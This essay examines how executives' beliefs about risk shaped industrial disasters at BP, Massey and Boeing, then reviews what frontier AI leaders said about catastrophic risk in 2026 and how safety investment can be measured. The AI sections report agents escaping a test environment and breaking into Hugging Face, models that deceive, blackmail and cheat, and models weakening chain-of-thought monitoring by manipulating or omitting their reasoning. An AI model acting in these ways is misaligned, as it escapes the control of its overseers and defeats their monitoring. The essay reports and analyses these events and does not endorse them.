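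Many people warned of an accident. A 2002 study that BP shared with executives in London raised serious concerns about a major incident and counted more than 80 hydrocarbon leaks in two years. A follow-up review that year attributed the refinery's condition to a decade of reduced maintenance. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported that they had never seen such intense worry about a catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment. The refinery's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

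It is less clear how much of this Browne knew. The refining division's report to him for 2004 described "real advancements" in safety and left out the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City that year. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said BP's executives and directors "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and risk information, as Claims Journal reported in 2007. Better reporting to them might have helped if they did not get the information, but it would have made little difference if they got it and failed to respond.

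A second inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), looked more closely at BP's leaders. Former US Secretary of State James Baker chaired the panel, which interviewed Browne twice. Browne was well known for speaking about climate change, but the panel found few statements from him about preventing explosions. In one, a letter in BP's staff magazine in 2000, he asked all employees to take safety seriously after three serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. According to the Chemical Safety Board, he also told staff that BP would learn from such incidents, yet many managers, including executives, later knew little about the lessons of Grangemouth. The panel believed, with hindsight, that BP's refineries would probably have been safer if Browne had shown as much commitment to preventing large accidents as he did to fighting climate change.

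The Board concluded that cost-cutting by BP's executives had made the refinery less safe, while the Baker panel did not have enough information to say whether BP had ever intentionally withheld safety funds to save money. They could both be right, because an executive in London who orders a 25% cut is not deciding to leave a particular alarm broken and might not know that the alarm exists.

### How a low injury rate hid the danger

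Chemical engineers distinguish everyday safety from process safety, which means preventing rare, large accidents such as fires, explosions and toxic releases. Handrails and seat belts prevent common injuries, but not accidents caused by a corroded pipe or a broken level indicator. In 2004, Texas City staff recorded 48,000 observations of how people worked, but the programme typically did not examine equipment or management decisions.

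BP's executives mostly watched injury rates, which were better than the industry average and improving. In July 2004 the Texas City refinery told the visiting head of refining and marketing that its injury rate was its "best ever". But leaks and spills from equipment there had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far in 2005 might be the best ever. A BP vice-president later said that executives had considered stepping in further at the refinery but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

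BP's way of counting injuries made this mistake easier because it gave a death the same weight as any other recordable injury. Texas City normally had about 1,800 employees and 2,000 contractors, so the three deaths in 2004 would have added less than 0.1 to the number of injuries per 100 workers. The injury rate was also the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme for 2003 and 2004. Safety made up 10% of the bonus, compared with 50% for cost categories.

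A few years without a major accident are weak evidence that a site is safe. Suppose that a well-kept refinery has a 1% chance of a major explosion each year and a run-down one has a 5% chance. The well-kept refinery has a 95% chance of going five years without an explosion, and the run-down one has a 77% chance. A chief executive who starts out thinking that a refinery is equally likely to be either kind, and then sees five years without an explosion, should raise the chance that it is well kept from 50% to only 55%. A fall in injuries from 40 a year to 30 is much easier to see, and leaders may mistake it for evidence that a major explosion has become less likely too.

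The Baker panel thought that BP's leaders had made this error sincerely. The leaders had approved several measures to prevent large accidents and apparently believed these were enough. They also had a good reason to focus on everyday safety, because driving accounted for 70% of the deaths among BP's employees and contractors in 2003. But sincerity is a weak defence, because people inside BP knew better. In a published article on the Grangemouth incidents in 2004, three of its senior engineers, including the manager responsible for process safety at Texas City, warned that figures such as days away from work are a poor guide to the risk of a large accident.

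Browne and his colleagues had a false belief about one refinery, and their own reporting system kept giving them evidence for it, but they may not have tended to underrate danger in general. More anxious executives might have helped, but only if they had asked for different numbers.

### The same chief executive at five refineries

Carolyn W. Merritt, chairman and CEO of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, said in a statement that "safety culture is created at the top". The Baker panel's 2006 survey of BP's five US refineries suggests that this is only partly true. It asked respondents whether they agreed that refinery management put a high priority on process safety through actions and not just slogans. The table shows the percentage who disagreed.

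| Refinery | Operators | Operations managers |
|---|---|---|
| Carson | 17% | 0% |
| Cherry Point | 12% | 5% |
| Texas City | 29% | 6% |
| Toledo | 54% | 12% |
| Whiting | 16% | 4% |

All five refineries had the same chief executive, yet operators at Toledo were more than four times as likely to disagree as those at Cherry Point. The better cultures at Cherry Point and Carson largely dated from before BP bought them. Turnover among local leaders may also have mattered. Texas City had eight plant managers in six years and Toledo had five, and some Toledo staff thought BP was using the refinery as a training ground. These differences don't absolve senior executives, who decided how long plant managers stayed in the job. But local managers and each refinery's history evidently shaped how the chief executive's beliefs affected it.

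At every refinery, managers were also more satisfied than operators. At Toledo, 12% of managers were dissatisfied, so a chief executive who asked only them might have concluded that little was wrong.

BP's Toledo refinery had the worst survey answers in 2006, although the explosion had happened at Texas City. In 2022, a fire at Toledo killed two workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) connects the two accidents. One fire 16 years later is little evidence that the survey could predict accidents, but the answers gave BP no reason to relax about Toledo.

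### Massey Energy and Upper Big Branch

Don Blankenship, chief executive of the coal company Massey Energy, followed his operations much more closely than Browne did. At his trial, prosecutors showed that he received production figures from the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia every half hour. On 5 April 2010 an explosion there killed 29 miners, the worst US coal-mining disaster in 40 years.

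Federal investigators concluded that worn cutting teeth and missing water sprays on a coal-cutting machine had allowed a small methane fire to start. The fire then set off a coal dust explosion that spread through miles of tunnels. Mines prevent such explosions by spreading crushed limestone over the dust, a cheap and well-understood method. Massey had left the job to a small part-time crew whose machine often broke down.

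Blankenship had made his priorities fairly plain in a 2005 memo, in which he told mine superintendents that if anyone asked them to do anything other than produce coal, such as construction work, they should "ignore them and run coal". A week later he wrote that he did not consider safety secondary, but that second memo alone would give a poor idea of how he ran the company.

Blankenship also received warnings. Inspectors ordered miners out of parts of Upper Big Branch 48 times in 2009. That year a Massey safety manager, Bill Ross, wrote a memo criticising the company's approach to safety violations. In a phone call he recorded, Blankenship worried that the memo would look bad in court if a miner died. In another, he said that without the federal mine safety agency, Massey might blow itself up.

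Blankenship may have been exaggerating on the telephone. But if he meant what he said, he understood the risk of an explosion better than BP's executives did, and still ran a company that broke the rules meant to prevent one. This is a problem for any theory in which leaders who recognise a danger will pay to reduce it, because they may instead think the risk worth taking, particularly when it falls on other people.

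Massey, like BP, boasted of low injury rates, but a federal audit after the explosion found that Upper Big Branch had twice as many accidents in 2009 as the company had reported. Managers also kept two sets of records and wrote some hazards only in the set that inspectors did not normally see.

In 2015 a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to wilfully break mine safety rules, a misdemeanour for which he served a year in prison. It acquitted him of deceiving investors and regulators. The jurors did not have to decide what caused the explosion, and Blankenship still blames a sudden inflow of natural gas and ventilation changes that regulators had demanded. Federal investigators and an independent panel appointed by the state's governor rejected the gas theory. The trial is therefore good evidence of how Blankenship ran Massey, but the evidence that his management led to the 29 deaths comes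 from the technical investigations.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing's problem began in 2011, when it decided to fit the 737 with larger engines instead of designing a new plane. The chief executive at the time of the later crashes had not yet taken over. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

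Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around MCAS. Boeing told regulators that the system had already worked on a military tanker, but the 737 version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the new model without paying for simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required the training. An engineer's proposal to tell pilots more about MCAS could therefore have become very expensive for Boeing.

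Some warnings stayed at lower levels of the company. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. There is no good evidence that this reached Dennis Muilenburg, who ran Boeing's defence business at the time and became chief executive in 2015. The industry's safety record would have reassured him. In 2017, the year the 737 MAX entered service, nobody anywhere died in an accident on a commercial passenger jet. As at Texas City, a leader could look at excellent figures and sincerely believe that the system producing them was safe, but the 2017 figures reflected the safety of older planes.

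Ignorance is a much weaker explanation for Boeing's decisions after the Lion Air crash. Boeing knew that MCAS had contributed to the crash and began rewriting the software. The Federal Aviation Administration estimated internally that the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. Boeing nevertheless told the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown, and airlines kept flying it. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Muilenburg later told Congress that Boeing would have decided differently if it had known what it learned later. That is probably true, but he already knew enough in November 2018 to make grounding the plane a serious option. Shareholders later sued Boeing's directors over their part in this.

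Muilenburg is an engineer, so his case also counts against the idea that technical training protects a leader from this sort of mistake. Grounding the plane was certain to cost a lot immediately, while a second crash was only a possibility, and nobody could say when it might happen.

### Paul O'Neill at Alcoa

Safety specialists often contrast these leaders with Paul O'Neill, who became chief executive of the aluminium company Alcoa in 1987. In his first speech to investors, he talked about worker safety instead of profits, and some of them thought he was crazy. He required managers to report injuries to him quickly, with a plan to prevent the next one. When a young worker died at a plant in Arizona, O'Neill told senior managers that the death was their failure and his own. In 1996 he dismissed the head of a large division who had not told headquarters about fumes that made workers in Mexico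 ill.

Injuries that caused workers to miss at least a day of work fell from 1.86 a year per 100 workers to about 0.2 by 2000, while profits rose. O'Neill very likely contributed to the improvement, since he made safety his first priority from the start, dismissed people over it, and stayed long enough for managers to believe him.

Still, we know about O'Neill because Alcoa succeeded. Other chief executives have surely announced that safety comes first and seen little change. US injury rates also fell during those years, though by much less. Alcoa's rate was already below the national average when O'Neill arrived, so the company was already taking some care. A company can also lower this measure by giving injured people light duties instead of sending them home.

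Alcoa's figures measure everyday injuries, and BP's everyday injury rate was improving too. Someone who had seen only the two companies' injury rates in 2004 could not have told which controlled the risk of explosions better. O'Neill's insistence on hearing bad news quickly might well reduce large accidents, because at Texas City bad news moved up the company slowly and lost detail on the way, but the injury figures cannot confirm that effect.

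### Hindsight and the companies that did not explode

Kroll and colleagues argue that people usually knew about the hazards before disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but failed to act because of social, political and economic pressures. Texas City and Upper Big Branch fit this description well. However, investigators study the places where something went wrong. Suppose that 50 refineries cut their budgets, ignored audits and frightened their staff, and one of them exploded. Investigators would find many damning memos at that refinery, but nobody would have reason to look for the similar memos at the other 49.

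At Texas City, flammable material had escaped from the same stack in eight earlier serious incidents without causing a disaster. In most start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the level gauge's range. Each time such a warning ended harmlessly, managers and operators had a little more reason to think that it always would.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the evidence. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who were told how a historical conflict had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who were not told did. Investigators face the same problem. The Chemical Safety Board reviewed over 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews, and that much material about any big industrial site would probably include a few sentences that seem to predict a disaster.

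The better evidence avoids at least part of this problem. The plan that predicted a death at Texas City, the figures on leaks and the records of budget cuts all date from before the explosion. The Baker panel also examined four refineries that had not had the accident and found weaknesses at all of them. That makes it less likely that investigators saw a bad culture at Texas City only because they knew about the explosion, but it also means a weak culture is a poor guide to which refinery will explode, or when.

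These cases suggest that leaders can make a large accident more likely by cutting maintenance, rewarding the wrong measure or punishing people who report bad news, but they do not show how much more likely.

### How far this carries over to AI

Kroll and colleagues think that AI developers are neglecting what other industries have learned. In their view, a model's score on a safety test describes one component, while accidents arise from the whole system of people, incentives and technology around it. They also reject the focus on catastrophic risk from future AI that many leaders of frontier developers share, but their point about measurement doesn't depend on this. An AI developer could track how often its chatbot gives offensive or false answers, see the number fall every quarter, and learn almost nothing about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. This is an inference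 from Texas City, and nobody has shown that the head of an AI developer has made this mistake.

The comparison between BP and AI developers is weakest on warning signs, which made BP's failures easiest to prove. Refineries had exploded before, so engineers knew that leaks, overdue inspections and broken alarms were signs of danger, and BP could count them. AI developers don't have a long record of large accidents from which to learn which signs matter. They can count incidents in which a model deceives a user or evades a safeguard, but they don't know how many would indicate a 5% chance of catastrophe rather than a 1% chance.

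Frontier AI developers also lack agreed safety standards. US rules for process safety have 14 elements, from mechanical integrity to emergency planning, and BP's policy called for replacing the kind of drum that failed at Texas City. Investigators could therefore say what a careful refinery would have done. But two careful AI researchers can look at the same test result and disagree about whether the model is safe to release. A leader's belief about risk may matter more at an AI developer because there is less to contradict it. It is also harder to say afterwards that the belief was unreasonable.

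Refinery workers also had an advantage as witnesses because they knew the equipment and would be the first to die in an explosion. Employees of an AI developer may see problems that outsiders miss, but the harm could affect people anywhere, and it might come from a capability that nobody at the company had noticed. A safety-climate survey could still show whether employees think launch dates take priority over testing, but boards don't yet have an accident record they can use to judge which answers should worry them.

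## What do the heads of frontier AI developers say about risk?

Investigators used internal memos, interviews and recorded phone calls to learn what BP's and Massey's leaders knew. Most of the evidence about the heads of AI developers comes from essays, interviews and social media posts. These leaders chose what to say, knowing that staff, investors and regulators would read it.

### The 2023 statement and the probabilities

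In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it, but Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella did not. Nadella is the chief executive of Microsoft, which trains its own models and has invested heavily in OpenAI. Microsoft's chief technology officer did sign the statement.

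Not signing the extinction statement is poor evidence that a leader was unconcerned about risk. Musk did not sign it, but two months earlier he had signed a more demanding open letter, which called on developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The extinction statement made no request that specific and gave no probability, date or policy.

| Leader | Signed the 2023 extinction statement | Best-known probability of catastrophe |
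|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Yes | 10–25% (2023), 25% (2025) |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Yes | None |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Yes | "Non-zero" (2025) |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | No | 10–20% (2024) |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | No | None |
| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | No | None |

### How their positions have moved

Altman's views on policy have changed more than his description of the danger. In early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he suggested to US senators that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring official approval before a release would be disastrous. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform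 for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that on 12 September Altman backed Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" and wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

Musk has warned about AI the most consistently. He compared it to summoning a demon in 2014, and he responded to Amodei's proposal in September 2026 with "Dario is right" (Bates, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). In between, he announced xAI about four months after signing the letter that asked other developers to pause.

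Hassabis has gradually moved towards asking for outside rules. In July 2026, while still DeepMind's chief executive, he called for an AI standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). He also said there was a "precious window" left before artificial general intelligence (TechRadar, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*). In September, by then DeepMind's chair, he thought the details of Amodei's plan needed work but that its "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

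In 2017 Zuckerberg called people who talked up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". By July 2025 he was writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it gave away. He still rejected a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, writing that each lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Later that month he said that companies worried about safety could pause on their own, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, placed him closer to Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

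Zuckerberg argues that customers and courts will push labs to make AI safe. In his view, people won't use agents that ignore their instructions, so a lab that neglects alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want) will fall behind, and lawsuits will deal with the remaining risks. Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, noted that Meta had reached a settlement in August, worth billions of dollars, over claims that it built Facebook and Instagram to hook children. The settlement shows that liability can be expensive, but it came after the alleged harm. The argument about customers also covers only some of the risks. A terrorist seeking help with a pathogen would want a model that follows instructions, and the people harmed would not be the customers.

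In February 2023, when Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, Nadella agreed in a television interview that runaway AI would be a real problem and said the solution was to make sure it never happened. Two years later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the law would limit powerful AI, because companies could not deploy it unless some human was legally responsible for what it did. Like Zuckerberg, he expects existing institutions to do much to limit the risk.

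The views of the heads of Chinese developers are harder to determine. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public. DeepSeek sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli, rather than Liang to a state-backed conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. Chen was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, signed the safety commitments that 16 companies made around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, but these company commitments reveal little about what its chief executive thinks.

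### Amodei's essays of 2026

Amodei has explained his views at much greater length than the others, and his views changed considerably within a year. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027. A national security adviser would worry about five things: the country might have hostile aims of its own, terrorists might use it to cause destruction, a dictator or company might use it to seize power, it might put much of the population out of work, and the speed of change might destabilise society in unforeseen ways.

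On the first of these worries, Amodei thought that AI models behave strangely for many reasons, and he worried that some of this behaviour could turn out to be both persistent and destructive. He rejected the confident view that models will simply do what their developers train them to do, because developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat. He also rejected the view that training a model to achieve many kinds of goals will inevitably make it seek power, since power helps with nearly all of them. He thought this theory too tidy, because models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from their training data and do not pursue one goal single-mindedly. He thought humanity's odds were good if people acted carefully, but said that he did not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

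In January, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted only limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger. He also thought even a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep developing AI. By June he was asking for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

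In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement with China.

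Amodei still thought the pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone seriously, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei seems to have been responding to evidence, since both of his reasons date from after the January essay. But Anthropic's competitive position had also changed. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Anthropic was winning the race by September, and that a slowdown that applies to everyone suits whoever is ahead. Amodei himself promoted coordinated pacing as a way to give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

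The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), was mostly about law. Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and some control over the overall pace. He also objected to treating AI risk as a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that it can be very small if they make the right choices. He continued to oppose stopping altogether, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

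Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, was unpersuaded by Amodei's claim that careful work can make the risk small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it, and has to believe it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. This criticism is fair, and although it doesn't show that the belief is false, it is a reason to give Amodei's optimism less weight than his specific warnings.

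### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's most detailed statement of the year, *An Alien Mind*, on 6 September. He expected progress to continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, and feared that nobody was prepared for the consequences (Pachocki, 2026).

Much of Pachocki's essay is about why good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. Developers can reward a model for acting well, but the good behaviour may not extend beyond the cases they thought of. The agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of their training. Developers can also steer a model towards the well-behaved characters in the text it learned from, but Pachocki worries that a model pushed hard enough to achieve difficult goals may learn to bend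 its good-sounding reasoning to fit those goals.

OpenAI has therefore relied mainly on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. The company avoids rewarding or punishing this text so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reported that the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

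Pachocki thought the best argument for speed was that society would need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend itself against dangerous AI. But he concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards.

In the same essay, he wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He did not think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate AI research. His position is coherent, since a company that holds back alone may only lose its influence, but it means that a leader can sincerely fear the race and still take part in it.

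### Why two probabilities are hard to compare

At an event in Washington in September 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include a permanent dictatorship in which nobody dies. At a conference in March 2024, Musk gave a 10–20% chance that AI ends humanity. Neither gave a date. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%, Axios reported. Hubinger's number is lower than Amodei's, but he might well be more worried about extinction.

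The annual risk implied by an estimate depends heavily on the period it covers. If the danger is constant, a 10% chance within ten years is about 1% a year, while a 10% chance within a century is about 0.1% a year. Two leaders could therefore both say 10% but disagree tenfold about the risk next year, if one means the next decade and the other means the next century.

A probability also depends on what the speaker assumes about safeguards. Two chief executives might both think there is an even chance that the industry will adopt good safeguards. One puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% with good safeguards and 32% without them, while the other puts it at 16% with them and 18% without. Both would tell an interviewer 17%, but the first thinks safeguards remove 30 percentage points of risk and the second thinks they remove only two. That difference is far more useful than the overall estimate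 for predicting how much each would spend on safety, but interviewers hardly ever ask about it. Because estimates depend on safeguards, Amodei did not contradict himself when he gave a figure of 25% in 2025 and wrote in 2026 that the right choices could make the risk very small.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

Warnings can work as advertising, because a frightening product is also an impressive one. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly "a positioning statement" for Anthropic. Warnings also help with hiring, and Amodei is open about this. He wrote in the November essay that many of Anthropic's recruits had joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which makes those rivals more interested in the practice. If he is right, a reputation for caution is worth money whether or not a company's leader is afraid,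 and it also makes responsible practices more likely to spread.

The most common accusation is that leaders exaggerate danger to get rules that suit them. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, for instance by making rivals adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had kept issuing warnings despite being accused of hype and regulatory capture. He gave a better answer in November, quoted by Mowshowitz, when he said that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed and that compliance shouldn't protect companies from being sued. A company that mainly wanted protection would be more likely to ask for a single national rule that shielded it from stricter state laws and lawsuits. Strict rules could still burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic, so this answers only part of the accusation.

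A company's lobbying can also differ from its leader's statements. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of having long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, reported by Axios, was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI responded that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

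Investors give leaders a reason to sound calmer about risk. *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call* (Scott, 2026) reports that chip stocks fell 5.9% in a single session after Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for a slowdown. Share prices move for many reasons, and these were mostly other companies' shares, but a chief executive about to sell stock to the public would surely notice. A stock market listing can also push leaders to be more open about risk, because companies that sell shares to the public must disclose the serious risks they know about, and shareholders can sue if they don't.

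Liability gives leaders another reason to say less, because announcing that a product could kill people makes it easier for a future plaintiff to argue that the company foresaw the harm. Blankenship worried about how a safety memo would look in court, and an AI executive's lawyers could have the same worry about an essay. Amodei and Pachocki published theirs anyway, which counts slightly in their favour. Zuckerberg has less reason to dwell on catastrophe if he expects the courts to hold Meta responsible for one.

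These incentives could lead leaders to overstate or understate the risk, so we can't infer from them whether a given leader's real estimate is higher or lower than the public one. Even if every leader is honest, their views are subject to a selection effect. Someone who was certain that AI would kill everyone would probably not run an AI developer, and someone who thought the danger trivial would have little reason to write long essays about it. The people who remain tend to believe that the danger is serious and that a careful company, such as their own, can reduce it, and they may be right.

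The early date of some warnings is better evidence of sincerity. Musk and Altman first warned about AI before OpenAI was founded, and Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed. None of them had a chatbot business to protect at the time. But their early warnings can't show what the three men believe now, after years in which their wealth and status have come to depend on the technology.

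### Statements that cost something

A leader's statement is better evidence of belief when a leader who did not believe it would be unlikely to make it. For example, an outsider might think there is a 50% chance that a chief executive is seriously worried about AI risk. If 90% of worried executives would post on social media in support of an AI slowdown, and 60% of unworried ones would do so for the good publicity, a post should raise the outsider's estimate only to 60%. If 30% of worried executives would delay a major model for safety reasons, but only 5% of unworried ones would, a delay should raise the estimate from 50% to about 86%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why an act that costs a company money is much better evidence of worry than a post that brings good publicity.

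Most of the statements of September 2026 required little of the companies. Musk's endorsement committed xAI to nothing. Altman went a little further by promising that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which outsiders can check. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it expects that it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Having that in writing is useful, but it requires nothing of the company until its rivals agree, and by then pausing would no longer put it at a disadvantage.

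Admissions that embarrass the speaker's own company are more credible than general warnings. Days after OpenAI released a new model, Pachocki reported that the company's main method of monitoring its models was weakening, which he had little to gain from commercially. Amodei likewise wrote that Anthropic had had incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in, though less severe.

Delaying a company's own work is a greater sacrifice. Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to improve safety and security, and that it had not asked anyone else to go first. This was a good reply to leaders who wanted to slow down together. In November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and improve its alignment work. He called this "very substantial" in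 a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

The accounts of both delays come from the chief executives, who benefit from describing them as caution. Outsiders can't easily rule out other causes, as with Google's late Gemini model. Amodei's disclosure also came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Karpf had already remarked in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

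Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His resignation is strong evidence that he meant it. It is much weaker evidence about what Amodei believes, since Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but thought Anthropic was trying its best, and stayed.

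## How much do AI developers invest in safety, and how can it be measured?

A leader who fears AI can act on that fear by spending heavily on safety, but outsiders see very little of what developers spend. The companies have published a few percentages, mostly about computing power, and these measure different things.

### Money and staff

A dollar figure for safety spending would combine salaries, chips and payments to outside testers, which no other measure does. Only the companies have the records to calculate it. US accounting rules require listed companies to report their total research and development spending, but not how much of it went to safety.

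Even in a full set of accounts, the figure for safety spending would depend heavily on what the company chose to call safety. In October 2026, Anthropic described its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as it had to do before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic relabelled 1% of that as safety work, it would add $8 billion to its reported safety budget, enough to pay 1,000 researchers $1 million a year for eight years.

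A company could relabel plenty of its work as safety. Guarding a model's weights against theft protects the public from misuse by thieves, but it also protects the company from competitors who would copy the model. Lawyers, content moderators and spam filters reduce some kinds of harm too. But a company might prefer to understate its safety spending when talking to investors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing understates how much the company would pay for safety.

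Staff are easier for outsiders to count, because researchers sign papers, list their jobs online and sometimes announce why they are leaving. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members when the company disbanded it in May 2024 (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI had roughly 770 employees six months earlier, so the team was probably no more than about 3% of the company. Other OpenAI staff also worked on safety, but any count of them depends on job titles, which the company can change at will.

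Headcount also doesn't show whether staff have the chips and authority to do their jobs, and it is becoming less informative as AI takes over more of the work. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Much of the company's oversight is also automatic. Each week its monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work and pass roughly the 50 most urgent to people. A small team could be enough if the automatic filter is good, but headcount doesn't measure the filter's quality.

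### Computing power

Safety researchers and the teams building the next product both need chips to do their work, so how a company divides its chips between them is a fairly direct sign of its priorities. Chips are also hard to hide, and their logs record what they were running. Anthropic called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

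Outsiders can estimate a developer's total computing power from its data centres and purchases, but they can't see how the developer uses it. Some of this information may never become public. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes measurements of AI research and suggests that companies might share the most sensitive ones only with governments or outside auditors.

Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety research. The share was about 12% for the part of research and development that AI systems carried out.

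Both figures are conservative, IT之家 explained, because Anthropic left out work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the computing power used to run its safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous use. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training a frontier model. A researcher who spends a month looking for signs of deception in a small model may use less computing power than a training run uses in an hour, so 6% of the computing power could easily support a much larger share of the researchers.

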